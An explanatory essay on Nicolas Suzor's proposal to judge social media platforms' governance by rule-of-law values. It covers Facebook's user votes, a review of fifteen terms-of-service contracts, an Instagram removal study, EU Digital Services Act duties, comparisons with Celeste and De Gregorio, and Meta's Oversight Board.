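# Nicolas Suzor's digital constitutionalism: judging platforms by the rule of law

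## Why Suzor asked whether platforms govern legitimately

The Australian legal scholar Nicolas Suzor uses the term "digital constitutionalism" for the project of working out what limits to set on power in the digital age, though other authors define it differently. He writes mainly about platforms, which are online services, such as social networks, that host what their users post. Platforms steer users' behaviour through written rules, software design, the ranking of posts and moderation, which together are called governance by platforms. Suzor proposes to judge this governance by the values of the rule of law, the ideal that people who hold power should not use it arbitrarily, but under known rules that also bind them.

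Suzor is a law professor at Queensland University of Technology and a member of the Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals about what Facebook and Instagram should allow or remove, according to the university's staff page, *Professor Nicolas Suzor*. *Publications*, a list on his website, includes a 2010 article on the rule of law in virtual communities and a 2018 article in Social Media + Society that gave his proposal for digital constitutionalism its best-known form. Suzor set out the reasoning at length in *Digital constitutionalism*, a public conference draft of the 2018 article dated September 2016. His 2019 book, *Lawless*, extended the argument from social networks to search engines and the companies that run the internet's infrastructure.

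### Facebook's user votes

The 2016 draft opens with an experiment at Facebook. In February 2009 the company changed its terms of service, the standard contract that users accept to use a platform. According to Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos in *A Democracy called Facebook?*, the new wording let Facebook keep using people's information for advertising indefinitely after they had left. Users and privacy groups protested, and Facebook backed down. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, promised users a large say in the terms from then on, calling them "the governing document that we'll all live by".

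On 26 February, Facebook (2009) announced that users could comment on proposed changes to its terms, and that proposals with enough comments would go to a vote. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active registered users took part, and would otherwise be advisory. The procedure did not cover decisions about Facebook's products. The threshold for a vote was 7,000 comments, and Engelmann and colleagues found that only two of eleven proposals reached it over three years. Including the founding vote, which needed no comments, there were three votes.

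None of Facebook's user votes came near the 30% turnout needed to make the result binding. In April 2009, more than 600,000 of its 200 million active users voted, and about three quarters of them approved the new governing documents. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported that Facebook would adopt the result even though it didn't have to, and would consider lowering the threshold. The threshold was still 30% when Schrage (2012), in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, invited more than 900 million users to vote on a further revision. The Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* reported that 342,632 people voted and about 297,883 of them wanted to keep the old documents, but Facebook adopted the new ones.

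Facebook's last user vote, in December 2012, was on a package of changes that included ending such votes. *Our Site Governance Vote* (Schrage, 2012) reported that 589,141 of 668,872 voters (88%) opposed the changes. Turnout was too low to make the result binding, so it was only advisory, and Facebook put the changes into effect the same day. Engelmann and colleagues put the number of active users at 1.06 billion. By that count, turnout was about 0.06%, and a binding vote would have needed about 318 million people.

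The 88% is not a reliable measure of what Facebook's users thought, because fewer than one in a thousand voted and people who object to a change have more reason to vote. The low turnout is also poor evidence that users were content. Engelmann and colleagues analysed 5,269 comments that users posted around the final vote and found repeated complaints that nobody had heard about it. Some people found the notice in a spam or "other messages" folder after voting had closed.

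Schrage defended Facebook in June 2012 by arguing that regulators now held it accountable in ways they had not in 2009. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission brought regular privacy audits, the Irish data protection authority had completed its own audit, and Facebook, as a public company, answered to the securities regulator. His argument is fair as it applies to privacy and investors, but this oversight does little for someone who thinks Facebook took down a post unfairly.

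In the draft, Suzor calls the 30% threshold unrealistically high, which it plainly was, though a threshold low enough to make the last vote binding would have let a tiny minority decide for everyone. It is more telling that the outcome depended on Facebook each time. The company honoured a vote that fell short of the threshold but went its way, and did not honour those that fell short and went against it. Facebook could also remove the right to vote, because that right existed only in documents the company could amend.

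### What contract law leaves out

Zuckerberg saw the terms as a governing document, but a court treats them as a consumer contract, in which a person agrees to conditions in return for access to a service. Suzor borrows a formula from the legal scholar James Grimmelmann to describe this relationship as one of firm to consumer, not sovereign to citizen. Suzor thinks Zuckerberg was right that the terms govern, but that the law has no way of recognising this.

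Constitutional law contains the protections an aggrieved user would want, such as freedom of speech and due process, which means a fair procedure before a decision, with reasons, appeal and independent review after it. But constitutional rights generally bind only the state. Contract law does apply to platforms. It mainly concerns whether the user agreed to the terms and what they provide, and the terms generally give the platform close to complete discretion. A user who loses an account and suspects bias will therefore usually find no broken promise to sue over. Suzor sums up the legal answer to such complaints as "if you don't like it, leave". In *The Responsibilities of Platforms*, a shorter paper for a Berlin conference that October, Suzor (2016) wrote that the law has "no established language" for deciding where the limits on private platform governance should lie.

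A platform that suspends someone for breaking its rules is punishing them, whereas the remedies of contract law mostly compensate for losses. In a 2012 article in the Mercer Law Review, Suzor argued that such penalties fall between criminal law and contract, and that lawyers had underestimated the harm these penalties do because the offences seemed "virtual". Fairfield (2008) had already concluded in *Contractual Governance of Virtual Worlds* that private contracts could not by themselves make up the social contract of an online world.

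The answer that unhappy users can leave has more merit than it first appears. In his *Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), John Perry Barlow hoped that online communities would write rules "more humane and fair" than those of governments. The legal scholars Johnson and Post had argued a year earlier that communities free of geography could fit their rules to their members' values more closely than any representative democracy. If people really can choose among many sets of rules, the freedom to go elsewhere gives them much of the power that an election would. Suzor accepts this argument on that condition, writing in *Lawless* that companies' actions are "almost certainly legitimate" where consumers are free to vote with their wallets.

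So it matters a great deal how free people are to leave. In the draft, Suzor gives several reasons to think they are not very free. People are bad at valuing rights they may need one day. Platforms compete little over their rules. Anyone who quits an established network may lose the work they put into it and their means of reaching friends. He takes this evidence from a 2016 report by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and adds no measurements of his own. The case is surely stronger for Facebook than for a service with close substitutes. He also argues that the relationship between platform and user is less private than it looks, because the state creates the platform's property rights and enforces its contracts.

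Terms of service also have to do "double duty", Suzor observes in the draft. They reserve the platform's complete discretion over how the network works and who may use it, but they also disclaim responsibility for what users do when anyone else (copyright owners, people with a grievance, governments) wants the platform to use that control for some other purpose. Platforms can hold both positions only by presenting themselves as private spaces whose users are independent adults who accept the owner's control as a condition of entry and remain responsible for their own conduct.

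The two claims are compatible, and American law had allowed both for years because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gave platforms almost complete protection from liability for their users' acts, except in copyright. The combination troubles Suzor because it lets a company direct what people do while answering to hardly anyone for it. In 2016 he thought this position was becoming harder to maintain. Google alone was receiving more than 65 million copyright takedown notices a month for its search results, American courts were finding ways around section 230, and the European Court of Justice had required search engines to remove links on privacy grounds. Governments were also pressing platforms to carry out surveillance and censorship that constitutional law would have barred governments from carrying out themselves. A company that polices its users for a government has a weaker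 claim that its network is purely private.

### Legitimacy and the rule of law

Suzor asks whether platforms' power is legitimate, meaning whether those who exercise it have an acceptable claim to it and use it acceptably. He writes in *Lawless* that a tighter definition is impossible because legitimacy depends on context and changes over time. He adds that people who exercise power have legitimacy because "we collectively give it to them".

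That phrase could make legitimacy a matter of popularity, but in the draft Suzor says he is evaluating legitimacy in a normative sense, that is, by a standard of how power ought to operate. Suppose a platform bans people on its owner's whim and its users are happy. If legitimacy were whatever people accept, there would be nothing to criticise. By Suzor's standard, these bans count against the platform however content its users are. The proposal depends on this normative sense, even though much of *Lawless* is about companies losing public support.

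Suzor judges platforms by the rule of law. Its core, which he takes from the English jurist A. V. Dicey, is that nobody should exercise power arbitrarily. Officials must follow the rules they enforce, and must change them only by proper procedures and within proper limits. Theorists disagree about what else the rule of law requires. A thin conception requires only procedural qualities, such as clear, stable and equally applied rules. A thick conception adds substantive rights, such as freedom of expression. If a platform banned all criticism of its owner, but published the ban in plain words, applied it equally and heard appeals, it would satisfy a thin conception and fail a thick one that protects free speech.

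In the draft, Suzor works mostly with the thin conception of the rule of law, arguing that people who cannot agree about rights can often still agree about fair procedure. He still includes human rights, as the last of the five groups of values he lists.

### From private power to the rule of law

Suzor's reasoning starts from the claim that platforms regulate behaviour. He adopts a definition of regulation from Scott Burris and colleagues, "organized efforts to manage the course of events in a social system", which covers companies as well as governments. Platforms meet this definition because they write the rules of participation, design the software, build the algorithms that promote or bury posts, and employ the moderators.

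If platforms regulate, it makes sense to ask how well they do it. Contract law has no test for that and, in Suzor's account, no concept of legitimacy in governance, so the test has to come from elsewhere.

Following the legal theorist Brian Tamanaha, Suzor holds that every society benefits from restraints on arbitrary or malicious power, which makes the rule of law, in its limited procedural sense, a universal human good. Lawyers have historically applied the ideal to the state, but in a passage Suzor quotes, Tamanaha describes living under the rule of law as protection from the vagaries of other people, including monarchs, judges and "fellow citizens". If the harm is being subject to someone else's whim, a company can cause it too, so the values of the rule of law can also be used to judge platforms.

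The opening definition is weak because it is so broad. A tennis club or a strict parent also manages the course of events in a social system, yet few people would demand published reasons and independent review from either. Suzor distinguishes the large platforms by their importance. They affect how people communicate, learn and keep up their social lives, and every other interest a user has in a platform depends on having access to it. He draws the modest conclusion that "at least some platforms" may decide who belongs but should follow the rules when they shut somebody out. The inference is persuasive to the extent that exclusion harms users and the alternatives are poor, which again depends on how easily people can leave.

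Suzor writes in the draft that his framework "is not prescriptive", and that there can be legitimate reasons for not wanting a platform's decisions to be accountable or predictable. Unlike a state, which must accommodate all its citizens, a platform can serve a small community with particular tastes, and holding every platform to one demanding standard could restrict autonomy too much. Nor does he require full democracy of platforms, or even think it always desirable, so his criticism of Facebook's votes does not assume that Facebook should have become a democracy. He relies on what theorists call thin constitutionalism, which lets one examine how an institution makes and reviews its decisions without expecting it to have a parliament and courts.

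In *Lawless*, Suzor writes that it would be "disastrous" to hold private platforms directly to the same high standard as governments. Governments control armies and police, levy taxes and imprison people, and the standard citizens hold them to creates a heavy bureaucratic burden.

Even if a platform may depart from any of these values, Suzor argues in the draft that they show what users are giving up, and therefore what users must really have consented to. A hobby forum whose founder deletes posts on a whim can be unobjectionable if everyone who joins knows this and can easily leave. Suzor does not think that clicking "I agree" to a contract nobody reads amounts to that kind of consent.

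## The standards, and how platforms measured up

At the end of the 2016 draft, Suzor lists five groups of values: consent, transparency, equality and predictability, due process, and substantive human rights. He calls the list a starting point and accepts that other values may matter too.

### The five groups of values

Suzor puts meaningful consent first because he thinks legitimacy depends on some consensus that the regulator has a right to govern. Users must know what they are accepting, even if they don't vote on the rules, so the important rules have to be clear, well known and unsurprising. He also asks platforms to consult users genuinely about changes, and to let people leave without losing their work or the ability to reach their friends. A platform fails if it hides a surprising rule in small print, or if people stay mainly because their photographs and contacts are stuck there.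 The condition about contacts is very demanding because, although a company can let people download their photographs, those who leave can keep messaging friends who stay only if their new service connects to the old one.

For transparency, Suzor wants platforms to publish useful, detailed summaries of how they enforce their rules. The argument is that a platform earns legitimacy partly by accounting for its conduct to people who can hold it to some standard, and they need information to do that. In 2016 many companies already issued transparency reports, but these covered demands from governments and from copyright or privacy claimants. The companies generally disclosed little about how they enforced their own terms, so they fell short of Suzor's standard.

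Equality and predictability require a platform to apply the same rules to everyone, keep them stable enough to guide behaviour, and tell people the reasons for decisions that affect them. Facebook's treatment of breastfeeding photographs fell short of this. A spokesman distinguished mothers sharing their experiences from "pictures of naked women who happen to be holding a baby". Facebook later clarified that it would remove photographs showing a fully exposed breast if the child was not "actively engaged" in nursing, but people kept arguing about what that meant. Suzor accepts that some ambiguity is unavoidable, because no rule written in ordinary language settles every case. He is more troubled by rules that users never see. In 2012 the website Gawker obtained the manual that Facebook gave its outsourced moderators. The manual banned photographs of illegal drugs but expressly allowed marijuana.

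Legal systems cope with imprecise rules by requiring impartial decision makers, stated reasons, limited discretion and an appeal to someone independent. Suzor's due process standard applies the same requirements to platforms. If the team that deleted a post also makes the final decision on the complaint, the platform fails the independence requirement, even if the team is careful and honest.

It is hardest to define when a platform has failed to meet the standard of substantive human rights. Suzor draws on the United Nations' guiding principles for business, under which states have the main duty to protect human rights but companies should avoid infringing them. He thinks platforms have some responsibility for human rights, but sees little agreement about how much or what form it should take.

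Suzor concentrates on procedure because rights conflict, countries resolve the conflicts differently, and he doesn't think any one list of substantive rights could suit every platform. A support group for recovering alcoholics and a site for political satire could sensibly forbid quite different things, but it would be reasonable to expect both to explain why they expelled someone. He leaves the content of the rules to political argument, rather than to taste or the market, and he expects that argument to be difficult and never quite finished.

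### Fifteen contracts

In the draft, Suzor applied the procedural standards to the terms of service of fifteen platforms (the published article has fourteen). He chose the largest English-language social media platforms by traffic, from Facebook, Twitter and LinkedIn down to smaller services such as Meetup, Classmates and Ask.fm, because these were likely to have the most effect on people's civil and political rights. He read each contract for limits on the platform's power, procedures for suspending and closing accounts, transparency about the rules and their enforcement, ways of changing the rules, and ways of resolving disputes. He did not code for substantive rights.

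Most of the platforms reserved the right to close an account at any time, and most added that they could do so for any reason or none. All reserved the right to remove what users posted. Some promised to remove only material that broke their rules, though usually the platform only had to believe that it did. Others reserved broader powers. LinkedIn, for example, could remove anything at its sole discretion, with or without notice.

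Every platform could also change its terms on its own. About half promised to notify users of changes, by email or by a notice on the site. Several left it to users to keep checking the terms. Only Facebook promised users a chance to comment before a change took effect, which was all that remained of its experiment with voting.

Platforms did best on clarity. More than half the contracts used plainer English, which Suzor calls a major change over the previous decade, and Twitter, Pinterest, Tumblr and Tagged had added simple annotations. Many contracts were still too long and complex for a lay reader. Some platforms also published readable community guidelines, but these often had little legal weight. None claimed to be complete, so a user who followed them could still lose a post under an unwritten rule.

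None of the contracts set up a formal internal appeal. Users who wanted to challenge a decision had to go to court or to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Six platforms made arbitration compulsory, and three of those agreed to pay for it. Suzor notes that arbitration can be cheaper than a lawsuit but tends to favour companies, which use it repeatedly, unless it is designed to protect consumers. Almost all the platforms required users to bring disputes in the company's home jurisdiction, and a few tried to ban class actions. All the platforms either excluded their liability or capped it at $100 or a similar sum.

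### Facebook's termination clause

Until May 2009, Facebook's terms allowed it to close an account and delete everything in it "for any reason, or no reason", with or without notice. The clause was clear, but a user who read it would not learn how to keep their account, and so could hardly be said to have consented to any particular rule.

The clause does worse on the other standards. It provided no transparency, because Facebook owed the user neither notice nor an explanation. Facebook could close one of two identical accounts and leave the other open without breaching the contract. An appeal would have been pointless even if one had existed, because Facebook needed no reason for its decision and the user would have had no grounds to challenge it. The same wording would have allowed Facebook to close an account because of its owner's politics, a concern that falls under the standard of substantive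 rights.

The replacement clause let Facebook withdraw all or part of the service from people who violated "the letter or spirit" of its terms, or who created "risk or possible legal exposure" for the company. Suzor found this the most generous clause in his sample (Instagram, which Facebook had bought, used almost the same terms) but still thought it gave Facebook almost complete control. The word "spirit" allows for unwritten rules, and a user who attracts bad publicity creates a risk. The clause also added no duty to give reasons or hear appeals.

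Suzor describes the change in Facebook's terms as primarily cosmetic, which seems slightly too harsh. Unlike the old clause, the new one at least lets users argue that they broke no rule and created no risk, and in principle a court could decide whether they are right. In practice the cap on liability made such a case hardly worth bringing. But when Suzor wrote in the abstract of his Berlin conference paper that all fifteen contracts gave platforms "broad, unfettered discretion", "unfettered" was too strong a word for Facebook's.

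Clauses like these matter even though platforms seldom rely on them in court. In the draft, Suzor calls them a line of ultimate defence, meant to keep governance disputes away from legal review. A company that can exclude anyone for any reason can also make access depend on any other rule, written or unwritten.

### From contracts to practice

The review is good evidence of how much power platforms reserved for themselves but weak evidence of how they used it, because a company may run a careful appeals team despite a dreadful contract, or ignore a fair one. Suzor acknowledges this in the draft, saying that the next step must be to examine governance in practice and that good data on platforms' decisions are hard to get.

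He also acknowledges that the sample leans towards the West and the United States. He wanted contracts governed mostly by American or similar law, which makes them easier to compare. The ranking he used averaged three traffic measures, two of which covered only the United States. It included VK, a Russian network, but not YouTube or Reddit. He gave the platforms no scores and reports many of his results as "most", "several" or "about half". Readers therefore cannot tell whether Pinterest did better overall than Tumblr, or repeat the exercise later to measure change.

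In *Evaluating the Legitimacy of Platform Governance*, Suzor, Van Geelen and West (2018) reviewed existing research and set out the values that should underpin an index of legitimate governance. Scholars could use the index to rank companies' policies and practices and compare them over time.

A year later, in *The Rule of Law on Instagram*, Witt, Suzor and Huggins (2019) tested equality in practice. News stories had accused Instagram of removing pictures of larger women while leaving up similar pictures of thin women. The researchers asked whether Instagram treated like images alike. They chose this formal notion of equality knowing that feminist scholars had criticised it as too narrow.

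Their software collected the 20 newest images from each of 14 hashtags, such as #curvy, #thin and #stretchmarks, every six hours. About a month later it checked which images were still online. Of 120,866 images, 23,943 (19.8%) were gone. The researchers drew a sample of 9,582, about half of it removed images, and picked out 4,944 that showed women's bodies and did not appear to break Instagram's published rules. They sorted these into three body types using a standard set of photographs. A second person independently sorted 410 of the images, and the two sets of results agreed closely (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Because the sample had a far higher share of removed images than Instagram as a whole, they weighted the results to match the real removal rate.

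| Body type | Images coded | Estimated share removed | Odds of removal compared with Overweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 3,879 | 24.1% | 2.48 |
| Mid-Range | 524 | 16.9% | 1.59 |
| Overweight | 541 | 11.4% | 1 |

Images of thin women were about twice as likely to disappear as images of larger women, the opposite of what complaints in the press had suggested. The difference was too large to attribute to chance. Across all three groups, Witt and colleagues estimated that up to 22% of the images were potential "false positives", images that disappeared without visibly breaking a rule.

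The 22% figure is an upper limit, and the true figure could be far lower, because the software could not tell whether Instagram had removed an image or the user had deleted or archived it. Instagram could also have removed some images for other reasons, such as copyright. Images of women disappeared only slightly more often than all the images from those hashtags, so the figure alone gives little reason to think that Instagram singled women out. The gap between body types is more interesting, but it also has several possible explanations. People who post pictures of thin women may delete more of them, or such pictures may reach more people and so attract more reports. Moderators may also have taken special care with body-positive posts. The results can't be generalized to Instagram as a whole, since the researchers chose the hashtags deliberately and saw only public posts.

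Witt and colleagues conclude that Instagram appeared to enforce its rules arbitrarily, which is more than these data can support. Their argument about transparency is stronger. YouTube already told visitors whether a video had been removed by its uploader, by the company or because of a legal complaint. With the same information from Instagram, the researchers could have come much closer to determining whether its moderation was biased. The Oversight Board later used their work as background in its *Multiple Case Decision* on two posts that Meta, Instagram's owner, had removed by mistake.

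### Terms and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The contracts Suzor studied are now about ten years old, and Google+ and Vine have closed. In *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms*, Kang and McCosker (2026) examined terms they collected from 13 platforms between May and December 2025, including six platforms from Suzor's list. They focused on consent to the use of personal data, so their work bears mainly on his first standard.

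The terms ranged from about 2,000 words for Mastodon to about 7,400 for TikTok and Reddit, whose terms would each take an average adult half an hour to read. On the Gunning Fog index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, the terms scored from 13.4 to 22.1, so even the easiest called for some university education. Kang and McCosker also counted vague expressions, which made up between 2.9% of the words (Pinterest) and 7.2% (LinkedIn). The count is crude, since it includes phrases such as "third parties" and "personal information" that a contract may need. Only WhatsApp stated in its terms how long it kept data, but platforms usually put such details in privacy policies, which the study left out.

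Kang and McCosker found that all 13 platforms treated use of the service as acceptance of the terms, and that none committed itself in the terms to letting people agree to one use of their data and refuse another. Under the terms, anyone who objected could still only stay away or close their account. Kang and McCosker did not test the platforms' actual screens and settings, which may offer more choice.

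Platforms disclose far more about enforcement than they did in 2019, at least in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires it. Instagram now reports how many items it removes under each of its policies. Its fourth report lists 898,264 removals for adult nudity and sexual activity, about 87% of them automated. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) checked whether the numbers in these reports added up. Instagram's first report gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the listed categories accounted for only 4.9 million. Much of the gap may have been spam, which wasn't listed separately until the second report, where it came to 29.6 million. By the fourth report, the unexplained remainder was under 150,000 out of 6.8 million. Sekwenz and colleagues point out that EU rules require the categories to add up to the total, so even this smaller gap is a fault.

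After the EU introduced standard templates for transparency reports, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) carried out a wider check in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. They compared the eight largest social media platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with 630 million records of individual moderation decisions that the platforms had sent to a public database. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave information in their reports that conflicted with their database records. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million people.

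Better record-keeping would fix much of this, but it would not answer the question about Instagram. As Trujillo and colleagues explain, each record in the database describes a decision but does not identify the post. Researchers can count how often a platform removes content for nudity, but they cannot use the database to check whether it treated similar photographs alike.

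## Suzor beside Celeste and De Gregorio

Suzor's standards describe how a platform ought to govern its users, but not who should enforce them. Lawyers had argued about that question for a decade before Suzor wrote about "digital constitutionalism". Edoardo Celeste and Giovanni De Gregorio, two European legal scholars who now use the term, answer it differently from him and from each other.

### From Fitzgerald and Berman to Suzor

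Celeste (2019), in *Digital constitutionalism: a new systematic theorisation*, begins the history with Brian Fitzgerald, who argued in 1999 and 2000 that governments and companies share power in the information society, because companies regulate people through the software they write. Fitzgerald expected companies to go on regulating themselves within limits set by contract, competition, privacy and intellectual property law, and called this "informational constitutionalism". Celeste points out that, in practice, one country's courts cannot always reach a company based elsewhere, and that trying to do so may bring different countries' laws into conflict.

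Paul Berman, also writing in 2000, proposed that courts get around the state action doctrine, the American rule that constitutional rights bind only the state, and extend constitutional review to private companies. He thought constitutional cases would get people arguing about their fundamental values, whereas ordinary law dealt with everyday problems. Celeste objects that ordinary law can also put constitutional values into effect, which seems right. For example, a statute that forbids employers to discriminate applies the value of equality to private companies without anyone having to bring a constitutional case.

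Suzor's 2010 work combined the two positions. He treated an online community's terms of service as its law, and the limits that contract law places on those terms as its constitutional principles. Constitutional law can then be used to measure how well the platform's rules respect the values the state upholds, and to guide judges in developing contract law. Suzor found a precedent in Dicey's account of Britain, where the rule of law had developed through private-law doctrines without a written constitution.

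A German case illustrates how this could work. In 1999 a court in Bonn ordered the owner of a chat forum to readmit a banned user because the owner had not set the relevant rules beforehand. The judges applied the general duty of good faith in the German civil code, not freedom of expression or any other constitutional right, and in effect required that a rule be known before anyone was punished under it. Vagias Karavas, who discussed the case in 2010, read it differently. He thought the judges were prompting online communities to develop their own constitutions, since the state could no longer do it for them. Celeste describes Karavas and Suzor as two sides of the same coin: both accept self-regulation, but Suzor wants the state's values to guide it.

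Karavas also used the phrase "digital constitutionalism" that year, without defining it. In a later chapter, *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, Celeste credits Suzor as the first to use the phrase consistently, to describe the project of limiting private digital companies' power through constitutional principles, particularly the rule of law.

The objection about jurisdiction applies to Suzor's 2010 proposal as much as to Fitzgerald's. An Australian judge who improves Australian contract law does little for a user whose contract sends every dispute to the company's home courts, as almost all the contracts in Suzor's later review did. The objection applies less to the standards in the 2016 draft, because anyone can use them to judge a platform anywhere, but no court enforces them.

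### Celeste's ideology and process

By 2019 authors were using "digital constitutionalism" for quite different things. In 2015 Gill, Redeker and Gasser had applied it to "internet bills of rights", declarations of online rights by campaigners and others, and at first they considered only limits on governments. Celeste sought to reconcile these uses by defining digital constitutionalism as "the ideology that adapts the values of contemporary constitutionalism to the ...". Celeste uses "ideology" neutrally, to mean a structured set of values and ideals. The values are democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and the aims are to protect fundamental rights and keep powers in balance. A government that shuts down the internet and a company that closes an account can both interfere with someone's rights, so the definition covers limits on both.

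Celeste distinguishes this ideology from constitutionalisation, the process of producing norms that put its values into effect. In Celeste's view, the process begins as soon as people formulate principles, well before any become binding. Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights, which has no legal force, is an example. The president of the Chamber of Deputies set up a committee of politicians, academics, journalists and industry representatives to draft it. Claudia Padovani and Mauro Santaniello regard such declarations as only a precondition for constitutionalisation, but Celeste counts them as part of it.

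The process also includes constitutions, statutes, treaties, court rulings and even private rules. Celeste counts the decisions of arbitrators working under ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, who developed their own principle of free expression for disputes over domain names. Parts of platforms' terms of service count too, such as a clause that gives users a say in changes. Celeste (2024), in *Digital constitutionalism: a socio-legal approach*, argues that these sources stimulate and compensate for one another. If many unofficial declarations demand the same right, that may be a symptom of "constitutional anaemia", meaning that official law is failing to deal with a problem.

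This account is much broader than Suzor's but less useful for judging a particular rule. Celeste compares the process to Newton's third law of motion, in that when technology upsets the constitutional balance, an attempt to restore it must follow. Companies' own rules don't fit this comparison well, because a platform has no obvious reason to restore a balance that it gains from upsetting. Celeste acknowledges that terms of service can legitimise a company's power as well as limit it, and Suzor provides a standard for telling which they are doing. Facebook's promise to hear comments on new terms would count as part of Celeste's process, but by Suzor's standards it was a small concession in a contract that otherwise left the company almost complete control.

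### De Gregorio's account of European law

De Gregorio focuses more on what courts and legislators have done about private power. *How does digital constitutionalism reframe the discourse on rights and powers?* (De Gregorio, 2022) divides the EU's response into three phases. In the first, at the end of the twentieth century, the EU largely followed the American view of online services as neutral intermediaries. Its e-Commerce Directive of 2000 shielded them from liability for what others posted, provided they played no active role in it. De Gregorio argues that even the Data Protection Directive of 1995 was more about letting data move freely within the single market than about privacy.

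In the second phase the European Court of Justice took the lead. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, adopted in 2000, set out rights that the court could weigh against companies' economic freedoms. In Scarlet, the court stopped member states from imposing disproportionate duties to filter all internet traffic. In Google Spain (2014), it held that a search engine's operator was responsible under data protection law for the personal data in its results, even though other people had published that data. In the third phase the EU turned to legislation, including the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and, from 2022, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

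The phases work better as a description of which institution was setting the direction than as separate periods, since the e-Commerce Directive and the Charter both date from 2000. De Gregorio also says that the United States did not follow the same path. American law kept its immunity for platforms and, because of its emphasis on free expression, treated them as places where people exercise their rights rather than as a threat to those rights. De Gregorio's account can therefore show an American user why European law changed, but it does not offer that user a remedy.

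Grozdanovski's (2025) review essay *From Classic to Digital Constitutionalism* explains the distinction De Gregorio's 2022 book draws between two kinds of platform power. Delegated power comes from lawmakers, who give a company a public task. For example, when millions of people were sharing pirated files and prosecuting them all was hopeless, lawmakers turned to online providers to identify and block the infringements. Autonomous power comes from a platform's ability to write rules for its users and enforce them without a vote or a court order. The remedies differ somewhat. A legislature can attach conditions to a task it delegates, but it can control a company's own rules only by restricting the company's freedom. De Gregorio accepts that this freedom deserves weight and looks for a fair balance between platforms' business interests and users' rights.

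Data protection law has long required companies that process personal data to follow set procedures and justify what they do. Grozdanovski explains that as online services came to rely on personal data, European lawmakers extended similar procedural safeguards to the regulation of content. De Gregorio, starting from European public law, therefore reaches a concern with fair procedure close to the one Suzor took from the rule of law.

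### Where the three differ

Celeste's later chapter sorts authors by the legal sources they study. It places De Gregorio under the traditional approach, which focuses on constitutions and courts with constitutional powers. Suzor, with Fitzgerald, is under "functional and legal", for authors who see ordinary law, such as contract law, as serving a constitutional function. A "functional and socio-legal" approach looks beyond official law to private rules and civil society declarations, and Celeste's own "holistic" approach combines all of these.

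The labels are useful, but they exaggerate the difference between Suzor and De Gregorio. De Gregorio's third phase consists of ordinary EU legislation, and Celeste puts the philosopher Luciano Floridi under "functional and legal" because he stresses the constitutional role of many of the same laws. The label also fits Suzor's 2010 article, which Celeste cites for it, better than it fits Suzor's later work on platforms' own rules and practices. Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller, who sorted authors by subject in 2022, put De Gregorio's book in the same group as the 2018 article by Suzor, Van Geelen and West.

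Their definitions are close as well. *Digital Constitutionalism: What is it, what is at stake* (De Gregorio and Pollicino, 2024) defines digital constitutionalism as "the articulation of limits on the exercise of power in a networked society", which would also fit Suzor's view. They disagree more about where the limits should come from.

| Author | What digital constitutionalism is | Who should limit platforms | By which norms |
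|---|---|---|---|
| Suzor | A project of working out limits on power, with standards for judging it | Courts and lawmakers, though platforms' own procedures also count | Contract law shaped by constitutional values; rule-of-law standards |
| Celeste | An ideology that guides a wider process of constitutionalisation | States, international bodies, companies and civil society | Any norm that protects rights or balances power, binding or not |
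| De Gregorio | A constitutional response to public and private power in digital life | Mainly public institutions, in Europe the EU's courts and legislators | The EU Charter, court rulings and EU legislation |

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act turns several of Suzor's standards into legal duties that platforms owe their users in the EU, whatever the contract says. Article 14 requires platforms to explain in plain language what they restrict and how they moderate, including any use of algorithms, and to tell users about significant changes to their terms. This covers much of what Suzor wants from clear and predictable rules, but less of what he means by consent. Platforms need not consult users about changes, and the article doesn't help someone who stays on a network only because all their friends are there.

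The Act goes furthest beyond the old contracts in requiring platforms to give reasons for their decisions. Under Article 17, a platform that removes or demotes a European user's post, or suspends the account, must normally send the user a specific explanation. The platform must state the facts and the rule it relied on, disclose whether it used automated tools, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

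Article 20 adds the internal appeal that was missing from the fifteen contracts Suzor studied. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and platforms may not decide complaints by software alone. The company still reviews its own decision at this stage, which falls short of the independence that Suzor's due process standard requires. This arrangement also fits De Gregorio's worry about delegated power, since the law makes the platform the first to rule on its users' rights.

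Article 21 partly addresses both concerns. A user can take the dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified as independent. The platform must engage with that body in good faith and pays the fees if it loses. The body cannot impose a binding settlement, so if the platform refuses to comply, the user's remaining option is to go to court. Small companies are generally exempt from the duties on complaints and outside disputes, which fits Suzor's view that one demanding standard should not apply to every online community.

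On substantive rights, Article 14 also requires platforms to have "due regard" to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, when they enforce their terms. De Gregorio sees this as limiting how far platforms can set their own content standards. The requirement is a real departure from contract law, but it is vague enough that a platform could ban a good deal of lawful speech and still argue that it had due regard to those rights.

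Practice in 2025 and 2026 has been uneven. Platforms produce enormous numbers of explanations, which they must also send to the public database that Trujillo and colleagues used, but the volume doesn't show whether any one explanation helps the person who receives it. In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed or supply evidence. If that is right, those users could appeal but could hardly argue their case. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act, so these duties, unlike Suzor's standards, can be enforced by a regulator.

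### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, a different form of independent review, can tell Meta to restore or remove particular content. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules and their enforcement, but Meta can reject these recommendations. By September 2026 the Board had made more than 250 of them, and counted 60% as implemented or in progress. That figure includes unfinished changes and gives a minor clarification the same weight as a major reform.

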